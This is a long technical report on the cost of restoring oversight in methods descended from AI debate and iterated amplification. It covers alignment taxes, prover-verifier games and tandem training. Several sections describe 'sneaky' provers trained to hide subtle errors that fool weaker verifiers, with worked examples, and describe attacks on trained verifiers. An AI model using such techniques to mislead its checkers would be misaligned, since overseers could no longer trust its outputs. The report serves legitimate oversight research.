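# What it costs to restore oversight in methods descended from AI debate and amplification

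## Debate, amplification and how a cost of oversight is measured

Researchers at OpenAI proposed AI safety via debate and iterated amplification in 2018 as methods for training an AI system on tasks whose results its supervisors cannot judge unaided. Training a model requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably score a new economic policy or a proof thousands of pages long just by looking at it. A model trained on unreliable scores will learn to produce whatever scores well, whether or not it is good. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a weaker party, whether a person or a smaller model, can supervise a stronger one.

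Developers who mainly want more capable models also use the techniques behind debate and amplification. They have several models argue, split problems into steps and train against a checker, but they often leave out the weaker supervisor. The cost of putting that supervisor back depends on the method and, to a surprising degree, on what one compares it with.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game in which two copies of a model see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the models are trained to win it.

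"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of dispute to a point the judge can settle, so the judge does not have to consider every destination, or even every argument about these two.

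Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Working alone, a judge H can check a statement q quickly (in polynomial time), which is written H(q). With one model supplying evidence x, the judge can settle whether some x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). With a second model replying, the judge can settle whether some x survives every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds a quantifier. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play lets the same polynomial-time judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

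Perfect play and tireless judges are large assumptions, and the proposal's one experiment was small. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. However, the debaters were a search procedure with full access to the judge, and they could only reveal real pixels, whereas debaters who argue in sentences can make false claims.

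Irving and colleagues already worried about the cost of debate. A model trained by debate can answer without debating once it is in use, so the extra running cost might be zero. But learning to argue might take up capacity that a rival model would use to get the answer right, which would make developers less likely to use debate. Irving and colleagues had some reasons for hope, including that looking for objections to one's own argument is a good way to think. They did not put numbers on any of these effects.

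### Amplification

Iterated amplification replaces the opponent in debate with a team of assistants. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a question that is too hard into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns by imitation to produce such answers in a single step. This makes it a better assistant, so the team can handle harder questions in the next round.

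Suppose the question is which of two public transit designs is better. The person asks one copy which design would be more useful, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong. These questions can be split further, for instance by asking about construction and maintenance costs separately. The person decides how to weigh convenience against money, and the model learns that judgement along with the facts.

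Christiano and colleagues measured how much extra training and computation amplification needs by comparing it with ordinary training on the correct answers. They used five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Amplification needed modestly more training steps at worst, and about twice the computation per question. The computation doubles because the training answers have to be generated, and each one takes between three and ten calls to the model and to a second model that imitates how the person splits questions. Each answer is then used in about ten passes of training, so producing it takes roughly as much computation as learning from it. A separate machine generated the answers in parallel, so the elapsed time stayed the same.

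These experiments used a hand-written program in place of the human, so they don't measure how much human time amplification would take. They also needed tasks with known answers, because they compared amplification with ordinary training, which requires them. Amplification was invented for tasks without known answers, where this comparison is impossible.

### What later methods left out

In this report, the oversight properties are three features of these designs that help a weaker party supervise a stronger one. *Weak-judge legibility* means that someone who could not solve the task can still tell, by reading, whether the answer is right. *Process checks* mean that a supervisor, who is a person in the original designs, is involved in the steps as well as the result. *Honesty incentives* mean that training rewards truth more than a convincing falsehood.

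Debate has a weak judge but gives debaters a strong incentive to be honest, because each gains by exposing the other's errors. The judge's verdict, however, covers the whole exchange. Amplification involves the human every time a question is split up and every time the answers are recombined. Its basic form has no opponent to reward, although Irving and colleagues suggested training the part that asks the questions to catch contradictions in the answers.

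A *descendant* here is a later method that uses this machinery mainly to raise capability, whether or not it drew on the earlier work. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), for example, took its inspiration from the book *The Society of Mind*. In its method, several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers, and revise their own over a few rounds until they agree. With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, accuracy rose from 67% for a single copy to 82% on simple arithmetic, and from 77% to 85% on grade-school word problems. No weaker party judges the exchange, and no training takes place, so nothing rewards a copy for exposing a falsehood. Du and colleagues found the copies rather "agreeable". xAI has since used the same pattern in a product. According to its *Model Capabilities*, a request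 to the grok-4.20-multi-agent model launches several agents that discuss the query and collaborate on it.

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers removes the human from the steps. Christiano and colleagues had noted that amplification closely resembles the training loop behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, except that it has no external score and its objective lies in how the human combines the answers to subquestions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did use an external score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the first-stage model, R1-Zero, earned reward only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. It also avoided learned models that score the steps, because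 large-scale training tends to exploit their mistakes. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Other descendants keep a judge, but the judge is no longer weak. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and a verifier to find flaws in them, and in the final system one model does both jobs. Mathematicians scored proofs early on, but an automatic procedure replaced them entirely in the last two rounds of training. This system kept more of the original arrangement than most, since its verifier reads whole proofs and its reward favours admitting an error over denying it. But it dropped the requirement that someone less able than the prover be able to follow the check. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reversed the original arrangement by using frontier and open-weight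 models to score the answers of a small model, with about four billion parameters, while it trained. The judges' purpose was to supply an accurate reward, and the method did not consider whether a weaker reader could have checked the answers.

A *retrofit* is a change that restores one of the lost properties, such as adding a smaller verifier that the model must convince or an opponent rewarded for finding mistakes.

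### Three taxes and a conversion rule

An *alignment tax* is the extra cost of a safer system. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability, measured by how much lower the safer model scores on some task than the less safe one. A development tax is the effort and money that go into making the model safer, including researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release.

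The last two can shrink with practice and scale. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost between 5% and 20% of GPT-3's development cost, and that most of this sum would have been the same for a model ten times larger. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse its code and data and needed about three. A performance tax, by contrast, affects customers every time they use the model, and Leike expected it to matter a lot in a competitive market.

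Points of benchmark accuracy are hard to compare with money, so Leike proposed converting them into extra compute. The safer model uses more compute when it answers, for instance by writing several solutions and keeping the best, until its score rises from Z′ back to Z. If that takes T% more compute than before, the tax is T%.

Leike gave two examples. If the safer model must always write two solutions where the other writes one, it does twice the work, and the tax is 100%. If it must write four solutions on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplied 4 by 10% and arrived at 40%. The second figure does not follow the rule of the first. Take 100 tasks. The less safe model writes 100 solutions. The safer one writes a single solution for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other 10, which makes 90 + 40 = 130. The extra computing is 30%. In general, writing k solutions on a share p of tasks costs

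T = p × (k − 1),

which gives 1 × (2 − 1) = 100% for the first example and 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 30% for the second. Leike's multiplication counts the solution that the model would have written anyway. Applied to the first example, it would give 200%.

The rule implicitly depends on whatever picks the best solution. Suppose a retrofit lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, a second attempt succeeds 70% of the time regardless of how the first one went, and a perfect checker always recognises a right answer. If the model makes second attempts on tasks chosen at random, each one corrects a failure with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so winning back ten points takes second attempts on about 48% of tasks. If the checker first points out the failures, each second attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, so only about 14% of tasks need one. Neither figure includes the resources needed to run the checker. With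 a poor checker, even unlimited attempts may not recover the lost accuracy.

The measured cost also depends on the unit. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared cooperative debate, in which three agents each answered in three rounds, with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Both methods generated nine answers and almost the same amount of text, so counting only answers would show no extra cost for debate. But debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because each agent had to read the others' answers again every round. It also took 1.6 times as long.

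A tax can also be negative, meaning that the safer model scores higher than the other or reaches the same score with less computing. Leike again uses InstructGPT as an example. Human raters on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is hardly surprising, since only InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions, and it shows how much the measured tax can depend on which models are compared.

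### Compared with what?

A retrofitted model has at least three plausible baselines: the model before any of the training in question, the same model trained only to get answers right, and a descendant that already uses a lot of compute because it runs several agents or takes a vote among many samples.

Whether a tax exists at all can depend on which model is used as the baseline. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. The trained model was more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were about as easy for people to check, but it was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. The tax is therefore negative relative to the starting model and positive relative to the correctness-only model.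 Kirchner and colleagues used the second comparison when they described a *legibility tax*, as did Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

For a developer deciding what to release, the correctness-only model is a better baseline than the untrained model, which nobody proposes to release. But training for correctness alone requires a program or an answer key to determine which answers are correct, a limitation that goes back to the toy tasks of 2018. The cleanest measurements of the cost of oversight therefore come from domains like school mathematics, where oversight by a weak judge is least necessary.

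Using the third baseline changes the measured tax. For example, a retrofit might generate nine candidate answers and then make one more call, of the same size, to a judge. That is ten calls instead of one when compared with a model that answers once, a tax of 900%, but only 11% more calls than a descendant that already generates nine answers and votes. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is fair only if the nine answers were worth generating in the first place.

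Answers reached through debate are often more accurate than a single agent's, but the arguing adds little. Across 23 open-weight models and four kinds of question, Ferreira and colleagues found an average accuracy of 80.4% for a single agent, 84.4% for cooperative debate and 84.8% for a vote among nine independent answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found a similar pattern with five agents. On seven benchmarks, one small model averaged 72% alone, 74% with the best form of debate and 77% with a plain vote. Without the arithmetic benchmark, debate and voting were level, though debate used more computing.

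Choi and colleagues also offered an explanation, using a mathematical model in which each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks answers in proportion to the weights. After each round, it adds one to the weight of an answer for every neighbour that chose it. Since the agents begin with the same weights, the neighbours' choices on average match what the agent already believed. Its confidence in the right answer is therefore a martingale, meaning that it is not expected to rise or fall. A vote does better because it pools many independent draws, and if the right answer is the most likely one for each agent, a large enough group will almost always choose it. However, the model leaves out the content of the arguments, which the judge needed in the 2018 proposal. These results measure how efficiently cooperative debate raises accuracy, but they do not test whether a weaker judge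 learns anything from watching a debate.

A developer could also spend the same money on a bigger model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes two comparisons at equal budgets. In one, a single call matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts, unless the source text was badly corrupted. In the other, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting, a difference within the margin of error. But every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model, including debate, scored lower than one call to the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family.

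## Training a strong model to satisfy a weaker verifier

Most estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write legible solutions trace back to one experiment. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model against a much smaller verifier, then had people judge its solutions under a time limit. It is hard to say how much of the lost accuracy was due to legibility and how much to the design of the experiment.

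### The game behind the method

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the underlying game for yes-or-no questions. A trustworthy but limited verifier tries to answer correctly. A more powerful but untrusted prover sends it a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. The two players therefore have the same interest when the correct answer is yes and opposing interests when it is no.

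In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot, so it never had to search the whole image. If there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of whatever looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered no. However, verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

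Anil and colleagues took two terms from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the true answer is yes. It is *sound* if no prover can convince it when the true answer is no.

The game produces such a verifier when the verifier commits to a strategy first, before seeing the question. The prover then has to meet a fixed standard of proof, and Anil and colleagues proved that the players reach equilibrium exactly when the verifier's method is complete and sound. Other arrangements can fail. If the verifier already knows the question, it can settle on the right answer to it and never learn to check anything. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information against it. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, since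 neither gains by changing alone.

Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) shows that the proof fails without certain restrictions on the players' strategies, for instance that the prover's message is a fixed function of the question. Whether the verifier can ask questions also matters. On a toy task, deciding whether two small graphs have the same structure, a verifier that could question the prover learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. It picked a node in one graph and asked for its counterpart in the other. A verifier that received a single message and could not reply gained nothing from the prover. The OpenAI experiment used the single-message form.

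### Completeness and soundness for worked solutions

A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so Kirchner and colleagues had to change the definitions. Their prover π reads a problem x and writes a solution π(x), which includes a final answer. The verifier v reads both and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z reaches the right answer and 0 if it does not. The two conditions are then:

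- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same model family and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

The two conditions require that the helpful prover always give a correct answer that the verifier accepts, and that no comparable prover be able to get the verifier to accept a wrong one. The second condition, soundness, covers only provers of the same family because the practical question is whether to trust a model of a given size and training. No neural network meets either condition perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues settled for a prover that is usually correct, and a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions and seldom accepts wrong ones from an adversary with limited training.

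Kim and Lee objected that the first condition mixes accuracy with checkability. A model that gets some problems wrong may still write perfectly checkable solutions to the rest. They therefore require only that the verifier accept solutions whose answers are right: if c(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1. This version is better suited to measuring a tax. Under the original condition, a less accurate model is less checkable by definition, so one cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by making solutions checkable.

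### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and added 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT. They split these into two halves so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had already been lightly trained on mathematical text, including human-written proofs. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing as the verifier's.

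Each round starts with the verifier. It reads solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each. It learns by comparing two solutions to the same problem. If V(z) is the verifier's raw score for a solution, the probability it gives to z₁ being the right one of the pair is

σ(V(z₁) − V(z₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

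and training pushes this probability up when z₁ is right and down when z₂ is.

The prover, trained next, is a single large model that plays two roles, as instructed. In the helpful role, it should solve the problem and explain every step. In the sneaky role, it should introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without disclosing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful role for solutions that are right and convincing to the verifier, and the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. In the main run, the round ended when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's right ones.

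The next round starts from the original weights of both models. Only the collected solutions carry over, so the new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled the old one, and the new sneaky prover has to find others.

OpenAI gives an example of how the tricks changed. In the problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and concluded that her father is 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with the later solution.

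### Putting convincingness first

The theory requires that any solution that fits the prover's role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) earn more than any solution that does not. The obvious way to meet this requirement is to give solutions that fit the role the verifier's score and all others a fixed −2. Kirchner and colleagues called this the correctness-gated reward.

The reward that worked best breaks the rule. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the method subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores above average earns that difference if it fits its role and loses it if it does not. Every solution at or below the average earns −1, whether or not it fits. The following made-up batch from the helpful role, with an average score of 1, shows how this reward departs from the rule.

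| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Convincingness-first reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 3 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Right, convincing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The third row may explain part of the tax. The reward that Kirchner and colleagues preferred penalizes right and wrong answers equally when the small verifier gives them low scores. This gives the prover an incentive to avoid methods the verifier cannot follow, even if they work. The experiment does not isolate this effect.

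With the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing, and fooling the verifier did not get consistently harder from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles developed different writing styles, which would let a verifier tell right from wrong by recognising the style, without learning to check any mathematics. As evidence, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the convincingness-first reward, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. However, they had tuned the mix of training data for the convincingness-first reward, which they preferred, and did not test the correctness-gated reward on people.

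They also tried dropping the roles and rewarding solutions only for being convincing. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but a pilot study with ten participants found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. The pilot was flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired along the way.

### What people could judge

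The main human test was larger and better designed. Seventy-five contractors marked solutions as right or wrong, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions in random order. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They also left out problems on which a model's attempts were all right or all wrong, which made up about a third of the problems in each round.

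The model trained only for correctness became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI says the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

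Checkability training, as Kirchner and colleagues call the game, did better on legibility. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, until they did about as well as they had with the starting model's solutions. OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put final accuracy at about 60% for checkability training and 80% for correctness alone, which, given OpenAI's ratio, would put the starting model at roughly 40%.

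A gap of twenty points looks smaller when converted into extra compute, as Leike proposed. If a second attempt succeeds 60% of the time regardless of the first, and a perfect checker identifies the failures, then second attempts on a third of all problems would close the gap, using about 33% more compute. If the problems were chosen at random, 83% of them would need second attempts. These figures are probably too low, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. But the game does produce a trained checker that takes very little compute to run. Kirchner and colleagues found that it got better over the rounds at picking a correct solution from a batch. They tested it on batches in which half the solutions were correct, so the result does not show how much accuracy it would recover in normal use.

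### How weak the verifier can be

The verifier stands in for a person, and the gap in ability between people and the models they supervise may grow. Kirchner and colleagues therefore repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes. Training went similarly with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing. It failed with verifiers outside that range, in one way when they were smaller and in another when they were larger.

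When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the provers' solutions were inaccurate and hard to read. One solution from such a run discusses defining "useful concepts" at length and turns Shawna's age into a sum of money. A verifier too weak to follow a solution may reward text that merely resembles an explanation, in which case training does not push the prover to write anything better.

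When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers were accurate, but their solutions were again hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either failure.

The result at equal size is relevant to descendants such as DeepSeekMath-V2, which ended up with one model both writing and checking proofs. If the OpenAI finding holds more widely, a developer that trains against an equally strong checker may avoid the accuracy loss but should not expect the training to make solutions readable too. The evidence for this is thin, since the human judgements at equal size came from the flawed pilot.

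Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked the finished verifiers with new provers trained only to be sneaky. After the initial round, no attack on a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. Larger verifiers also did better on Hammond and Adam-Day's graph task, and the prover's help mattered most for verifiers that could not solve the task alone but could learn to with help.

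### Whether the gap is a true price

Several features of the experiment could have widened the gap between 60% and 80%. One is that the helpful and sneaky roles shared the same weights. In each round, the helpful role's accuracy rose and then fell towards the end, and Kirchner and colleagues suspected that it fell because the same weights were also learning to be wrong. They took the solutions for the main human test from the last checkpoint of each round, after this fall. An earlier checkpoint, or a separate model for each role, might have been more accurate.

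The two training programmes also differed in length. The correctness-only model trained for 8,000 steps. The prover in the game started from scratch each round and spent about half its training in the sneaky role. In the main run, each round stopped when that role caught up. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds stopped early and rounds of fixed length, but they did not match the amount of helpful training.

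A more fundamental problem is that the prover's reasoning and its proof were the same text. People often solve a problem with rough notes and false starts, then write up a clean version, but the prover had to write something the verifier would rate highly while it was still working out the answer. Kirchner and colleagues said this might make their estimate of the trade-off too pessimistic, and proposed the separate translator model that Kim and Lee later built. Kim and Lee also suggested letting the prover think before writing its proof, but did not try it.

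The correctness-only baseline may have been unusually hard to read because its solutions kept getting longer until they hit the maximum length. A reader with 45 seconds is bound to struggle with a long text, however clear it is. A length penalty might have been an easy way to recover some legibility. Stopping training sooner, at a checkpoint that was less accurate but easier to read, might also have helped. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that option but knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

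There is some reason to expect that training against a stricter verifier would lose some correct solutions even in a perfect experiment. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who accepts a model's claim only after it passes a series of checks. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If a false claim passes each check with probability 0.7 and a true one with probability 0.98, ten checks reject about 97% of false claims and 18% of true ones. Something similar may happen in training. A verifier strict enough to reject subtly wrong solutions will also reject some correct ones, and a prover that learns from those rejections may give up methods that worked.

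The one close replication, by Kim and Lee, found a larger accuracy gap between the two training methods. It used open models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The starting model solved 9.6% of the test problems, the model trained only for correctness solved 57.0%, and the model trained in the game solved 22.3%. Training in the game thus kept about a quarter of the gain from correctness-only training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training.

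Kim and Lee's replication confirms that the game as Kirchner and colleagues designed it lowers accuracy, but not that the loss is unavoidable, because the replication kept most of the design. Some of its changes could also have made the loss worse: Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, used another reinforcement-learning algorithm and rescaled the reward. They stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, and did not test legibility on people. Because the two studies' figures differ so much, 60% against 80% is best read as the result of one experiment.

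Both experiments used grade-school problems with standard solutions and known answers. The verifier and the prover both learn from an answer key, which limits the method more than it distorts the measurement. The training helps oversight only if a model that learns to write clearly on problems with a key still writes clearly on problems without one. Kirchner and colleagues hoped it would but did not test this.

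### Harder problems

Later experiments moved to harder problems and tested parts of the original design. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The researchers cut off the models' successful reasoning at various points and asked two small models to finish solving the problems. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. Adjusting for length barely changed this. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh of twelve for helpfulness.

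The tendency is weak and has exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, ranked first for helpfulness and was among the four most accurate models. The models came from different developers and differed in size and training, so the correlation cannot show how much accuracy any one of them would lose if it were made more legible.

Training against a checker does not always lower accuracy. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a reasoning model together with a second model, which judges its work piece by piece and earns reward for finding errors. Scores on AIME 2024 rose by 7.3 points for one small DeepSeek model and 10.0 for another. But the checker was meant to give more detailed feedback than a right-or-wrong mark on the final answer, not to produce solutions that a weaker reader could follow.

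Tandem training aims to make a stronger model write in a way a weaker one can follow, without using a verifier. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) had a stronger model write solutions jointly with a weaker one whose weights were fixed. Each word came from one of the two models, chosen at random. The stronger model was rewarded only if the joint solution reached the right answer, so it had to write text that the weaker one could continue.

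West and colleagues first tried this on GSM8K. Their stronger model had learned a special notation for calculations from the dataset and used it in 99% of its answers. After 20 updates of tandem training, it had dropped the notation completely, and its accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33%, still above the weaker model's 24%. A control run suggests that this loss was not another legibility tax. When the stronger model trained by the same algorithm without a partner, it kept its notation, but its accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%. West and colleagues think the algorithm caused the loss because it discarded failed attempts, so the model learned mostly from easier problems. When they changed the algorithm to learn from failures too and to give less weight to the partner's words, the model still dropped the notation but avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

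Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, then applied the method to competition mathematics with a newer training algorithm. They had reason to expect it to reduce performance, because earlier analyses had traced part of the gain from reinforcement learning to the places where a model's word choices change most, which suggests that a model's private language may be helping it to reason. Jiao and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved a set of puzzle games while planning in its own algebraic shorthand.

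The stronger and weaker models started as the same four-billion-parameter model, and only the stronger one was trained further. The researchers measured how often at least one of four attempts was right, first with the stronger model working alone and then with the two models taking turns at each step. They also measured, in units called nats, how hard each token of the stronger model's reasoning was for the weaker model to predict.

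| Training | Right alone | Right when taking turns | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, best checkpoint | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
| Correctness only, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| Correctness, with a strong penalty for drifting from the old model | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

Tandem training lowered the model's accuracy when working alone by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. Reaching the best checkpoint took 9.4 hours of training instead of 7.8, about 20% longer, but this extra time is needed only once, during development.

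The second row supplies the comparison that the OpenAI experiment lacked. Stopping early made the reasoning more predictable, slightly more so than tandem training did, but it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and did little to help the two models work together. A direct penalty for drifting lowered accuracy by more than five points. The accuracy lost by making reasoning legible therefore depends heavily on the method.

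But tandem training provides less assurance than the prover-verifier game. The weaker partner was an earlier version of the same model, so the difference in ability was small. Jiao and colleagues also caution that the two models can solve a problem together without the weaker one understanding the stronger one, for instance because the weaker model corrects mistakes or works out part of the problem itself. Neither tandem experiment asked people to judge the solutions or included a prover trained to deceive. The experiments show that a model can stay easy for a weaker partner to follow with almost no loss of accuracy, but they do not test soundness, the ability of a weak judge to reject a wrong solution written to look right.

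## Solving first and explaining afterwards

In the prover-verifier game, the prover has to work out the answer and persuade the verifier in the same text. Kim and Lee split this work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution for a weak verifier. If the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the pair is as accurate as the solver alone and the legibility tax disappears. But producing the second text still takes work, and that text can range from a short explanation to millions of lines of computer-checked proof.

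### Two translators and a verifier

Kim and Lee used the correctness-only model from their replication as the solver and kept it fixed. The translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, as the solver had, and played two roles. In the faithful role, it read the problem x and the solver's solution s(x), then wrote a version τ(s(x)) that was meant to convince the verifier and end in the same answer. In the sneaky role, it was also given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier read only the problem and the rewritten solution, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

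Training alternates between translator and verifier for eight rounds, much as in the original game. It aims at three conditions:

- Faithfulness: for every problem x, τ(s(x)) ends in the same answer as s(x).
- Completeness: if τ(s(x)) has the right answer, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every text z with a wrong answer, v(x, z) = 0.

Completeness is the weaker version, which leaves out accuracy. Soundness is stricter than in the OpenAI version because it covers every possible text, not just those a comparable prover would write. Faithfulness concerns only the final answer, so a faithful translator can still support that answer with an argument the solver never used.

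Kim and Lee proved that if the verifier commits to its strategy first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when all three conditions hold. Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes on the texts it receives, but some wrong solution would fool it. The sneaky translator would do better by sending that solution, so the players are not in equilibrium. Similarly, a faithful translator that changed the solver's answer could always do better by keeping it.

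The proof assumes that the verifier could, in principle, classify every solution correctly, which a small model can't do. A perfect classifier would recognise a right answer in even the messiest solution, so a translator could meet all three of the theorem's conditions by copying the solver's text word for word. Any pressure to write clearly comes from the verifier's weakness, which the theorem leaves out, so only an experiment can show whether the method makes solutions easier to check.

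### When the solver is wrong

In the theorem, the faithful translator's reward rises with the verifier's score as long as it keeps the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. So when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator gets the most reward by making the wrong answer convincing, which is also the sneaky translator's task. This does no harm at equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong solution, but a verifier that is still learning will accept some of them.

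Kim and Lee used a different reward in practice. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the method rescales the verifier's scores for the four so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version that changes the solver's answer earns −2. So does a version that keeps the answer but scores no better than average. A version that keeps the answer and scores above average earns its rescaled score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong. For a made-up batch in which all four versions keep the solver's answer, the rewards would be:

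| Rescaled verifier score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

Reversing the sign solves only part of the problem. In a batch of four, no rescaled score can exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing case for a wrong answer loses less than an unconvincing one. The translator does best with a version just above average. The reward therefore discourages making a wrong answer look as good as possible, but doesn't encourage writing something the verifier would reject. The translator also isn't told whether the solver was right, so it can respond to the reversed sign only when it can detect the solver's mistakes.

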